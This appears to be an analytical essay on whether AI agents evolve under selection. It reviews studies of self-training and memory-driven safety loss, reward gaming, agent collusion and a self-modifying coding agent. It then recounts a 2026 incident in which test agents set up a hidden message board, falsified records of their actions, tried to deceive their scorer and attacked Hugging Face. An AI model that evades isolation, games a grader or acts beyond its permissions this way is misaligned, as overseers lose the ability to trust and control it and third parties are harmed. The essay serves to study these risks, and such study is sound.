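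Changing the model means changing its weights. Shao and colleagues tested several systems that do this by training on tasks they generate, but these were research systems built on published weights. None of the studies discussed here tested a commercial product that updates its own weights while customers use it. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes training runs, in which rewards change the weights, separately from its pre-release evaluations. When training is separate in this way, a running agent can alter the notes, files and tools around the model but not the model itself.

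### Agents that learn from their own records

Notes can change an agent's behavior a great deal even when its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, fix software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies based on its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

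This agent had become less safe but not more selfish. An agent that stops refusing requests is more obedient to whoever makes them, and nothing in the test suggests that it would resist removal or attract more users.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to the selection argument. They invented 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave each agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In a similar example, a service agent learns that refunds earn good feedback and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked.

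If operators copied the agents with the best ratings, the refund habit would spread. This is a plausible way for agents to end up appearing useful without being so, a trait on Hendrycks's list. But nobody copied the agents, and Shao and colleagues wrote most of the records by hand. They saw similar results when agents built up their own records in simulated conversations, but relied less on this method because it was harder to scale.

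Agents also created and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. A harmful tool could therefore pass from agent to agent even if none of them had a selfish aim.

The changes from self-training were harder to undo. Clearing an agent's memory would not reverse them, and anyone who copied the weights would copy the changes too. Absolute-Zero sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps, tested the models every ten steps, and found that safety declined as training went on. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer from its own failures, lost its earlier habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.

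*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards during use can push an agent from the behaviour it learned in training toward "self-interested" strategies. In one experiment, agents solved maths problems either directly, which lost them 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first worked on easy problems, with their past results in the prompt, and then on hard ones.

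The researchers had trained a version of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool. It used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at the start but on only 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy on those problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

These figures don't fit the label "self-interested". Under the experiment's payoffs, the trained model saved about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less and lost 0.7 by getting fewer answers right. It had learned a habit from easy problems and applied it to hard ones, where it lowered its score. That is a serious fault in a deployed agent, but the agent isn't serving itself at others' expense. The habit also depended on the record in the prompt, so an agent that started with an empty record would behave as the first one did at the start.

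### Habits that spread through a group

Han and colleagues also tested whether agents would pick up habits from one another. Eight agents built on the model Qwen3-8B chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The other agents' capital stayed the same either way. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done and the result.

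When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it became more common from round to round, even among agents that the researchers had trained against it. In one run with a threshold of four, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and it often fell almost to zero.

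The agents in that run had identical weights, so the habit spread from agent to agent through the shared record, which is horizontal transmission. Nobody copied or retired an agent. The same process spread collusion in easy games and removed it in hard ones, because the agents imitated whatever behavior had just been rewarded, and the researchers had decided what would be rewarded.

In a third test, two groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, one assigned to push it up and the other to push it down. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini and the ordinary Qwen3-4B increasingly abandoned their assigned roles. A version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to keep its role rarely abandoned it throughout the six rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that present training methods offer only limited protection, although the training was effective in this test.

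These groups kept the same members throughout. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had already tried a design with generations in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). In their game, a donor can give up some of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. If both start with 10 units and the donor gives 4, the donor has 6 left and the recipient has 18, for a total of 24 instead of 20. Giving makes the pair richer, but in any one round the donor does best by giving nothing.

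After each game, the better-scoring half of the agents survived, and the next generation received strategies from the previous one. Vallinder and Hughes had each generation play twice and averaged the scores to make survival depend less on lucky pairings. Some populations grew more cooperative over the generations.

The survival rule counted only an agent's own score, but being stingy could lower that score, because donors saw information about the recipient's reputation and could give less to a stingy agent. This is the indirect reciprocity that Hendrycks doubts will protect people. The result doesn't contradict him, because these agents were equally able to help one another, unlike people and far more capable AI systems. It shows that agents can inherit strategies under strong selection without all becoming selfish, at least in a small game with models from 2024.

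### Who decides which agents continue

In the donor game, people chose the survival rule but did not judge the strategies themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, works in a similar way. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement, but it tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

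*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent and either adds it to the archive or discards it. Agents therefore change themselves, pass the changes on and leave different numbers of descendants.

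People chose the tests, though, which Boudry identifies as SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. The agents also cannot edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive; Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work. This set-up could favour deception more easily than self-preservation, because an agent would gain descendants by finding a way to cheat on the tests, but not by becoming harder to switch off unless it also scored better.

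Some later systems change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, guides its search by the performance of whole clades, each an ancestor and its descendants. A mediocre coder could therefore be a good parent if its descendants did well. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), agents can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more control over variation, but not necessarily over which variants survive.

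### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of whether they could exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

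About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

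#### Did behaviour spread between agents with the same weights?

Wijk and colleagues could trace some of the steps by which the practice of setting up personal mailboxes spread between agents. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox on the board, but no other agent posted in it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, created one because the main board had become overcrowded, and its neighbours began to use it. Around eight hours after that, another agent inspected a newer mailbox, noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This was the earliest case where the investigators could clearly tell copying from independent invention.

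Ways of falsifying the record of an agent's actions spread further, to at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. At least three agents seem to have found such a method before the agent whose version became popular. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because the experiment had crashed its system. The other two don't seem to have posted an easily reusable package, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be why few others adopted their methods.

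Participation in the attack also rose quickly, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. This looks like contagion, though agents with the same weights and similar problems may have reacted alike to the same news. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, with overlap allowed. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

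Agents also took on goals from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover an action against Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

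#### Did anything outlast a run?

The agent that founded the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer called that agent its predecessor and then coordinated much of the work. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues mention this only briefly because it fell outside the period they had agreed to investigate.

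Some behavior persisted even after the agents' notes were erased. On 12 May, agents began leaving messages on a board during training. On 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software they were using, which erased the board, but by 8 July agents had created another. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while the first board existed, and training had rewarded improvised communication. The most serious forms of it, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The tendency to build a board was in the model's weights, so erasing the board did not remove it.

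That tendency came from a developer training a model, although the developer didn't want it. OpenAI believes it began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together with an official collaboration tool. A fixed model with the same weights could start a new board without reading any of the old one.

#### Was there selection without people?

For a time, nobody decided which of the agents' practices should survive, partly because people misjudged what they saw. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June, staff linked other unusual activity to a message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the second board appeared. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models and locking down their weights. Two days later, it stopped training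 models derived from the one responsible.

But the agents themselves did not gain copies by joining in or by posting useful discoveries. OpenAI launched them in several sets with different budgets. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, so coordinating well did not help an agent survive.

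Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from other agents, because the results could help the rest cheat. This counts as selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, which includes helping other AI systems at people's expense, but it is close to the opposite of self-preservation. Kin selection can't explain these sacrifices, because they didn't lead to more copies of the agents' weights.

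The evidence from this incident has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they investigated, and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to catch. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. It reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incident shows how habits can spread among capable agents, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

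### Which links appeared together

| | Agents changed | Other agents inherited the change | Changed agents left more successors | People did not select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, past records and self-training | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Collusion game | Yes | Yes, between contemporaries | No | Partly: researchers set the payoffs |
| Donor game | Yes, in new agents' strategies | Yes | Yes | No: researchers set the survival rule |
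| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: researchers chose the tests |
| Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes, through messages and notes | No | Yes, for 11 days |

If the agents are the population, no case has all four links. The donor game and the Darwin Gödel Machine had real generations, but people wrote the rules. In the Hugging Face incident, people were not selecting, but agents did not gain successors by succeeding.

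The answer changes if we treat the practices on the board as the population. Agents invented mailboxes and ways to falsify records, other agents copied them, and some versions spread much further than others without a person choosing among them. So all four links were present for a few days. The mailboxes spread because they made a crowded board easier to use, and the falsified records spread because agents hoped to cheat the scorer. Both practices could spread without making an agent harder to remove, and none of these studies measured whether an agent that became harder to remove would leave more successors.
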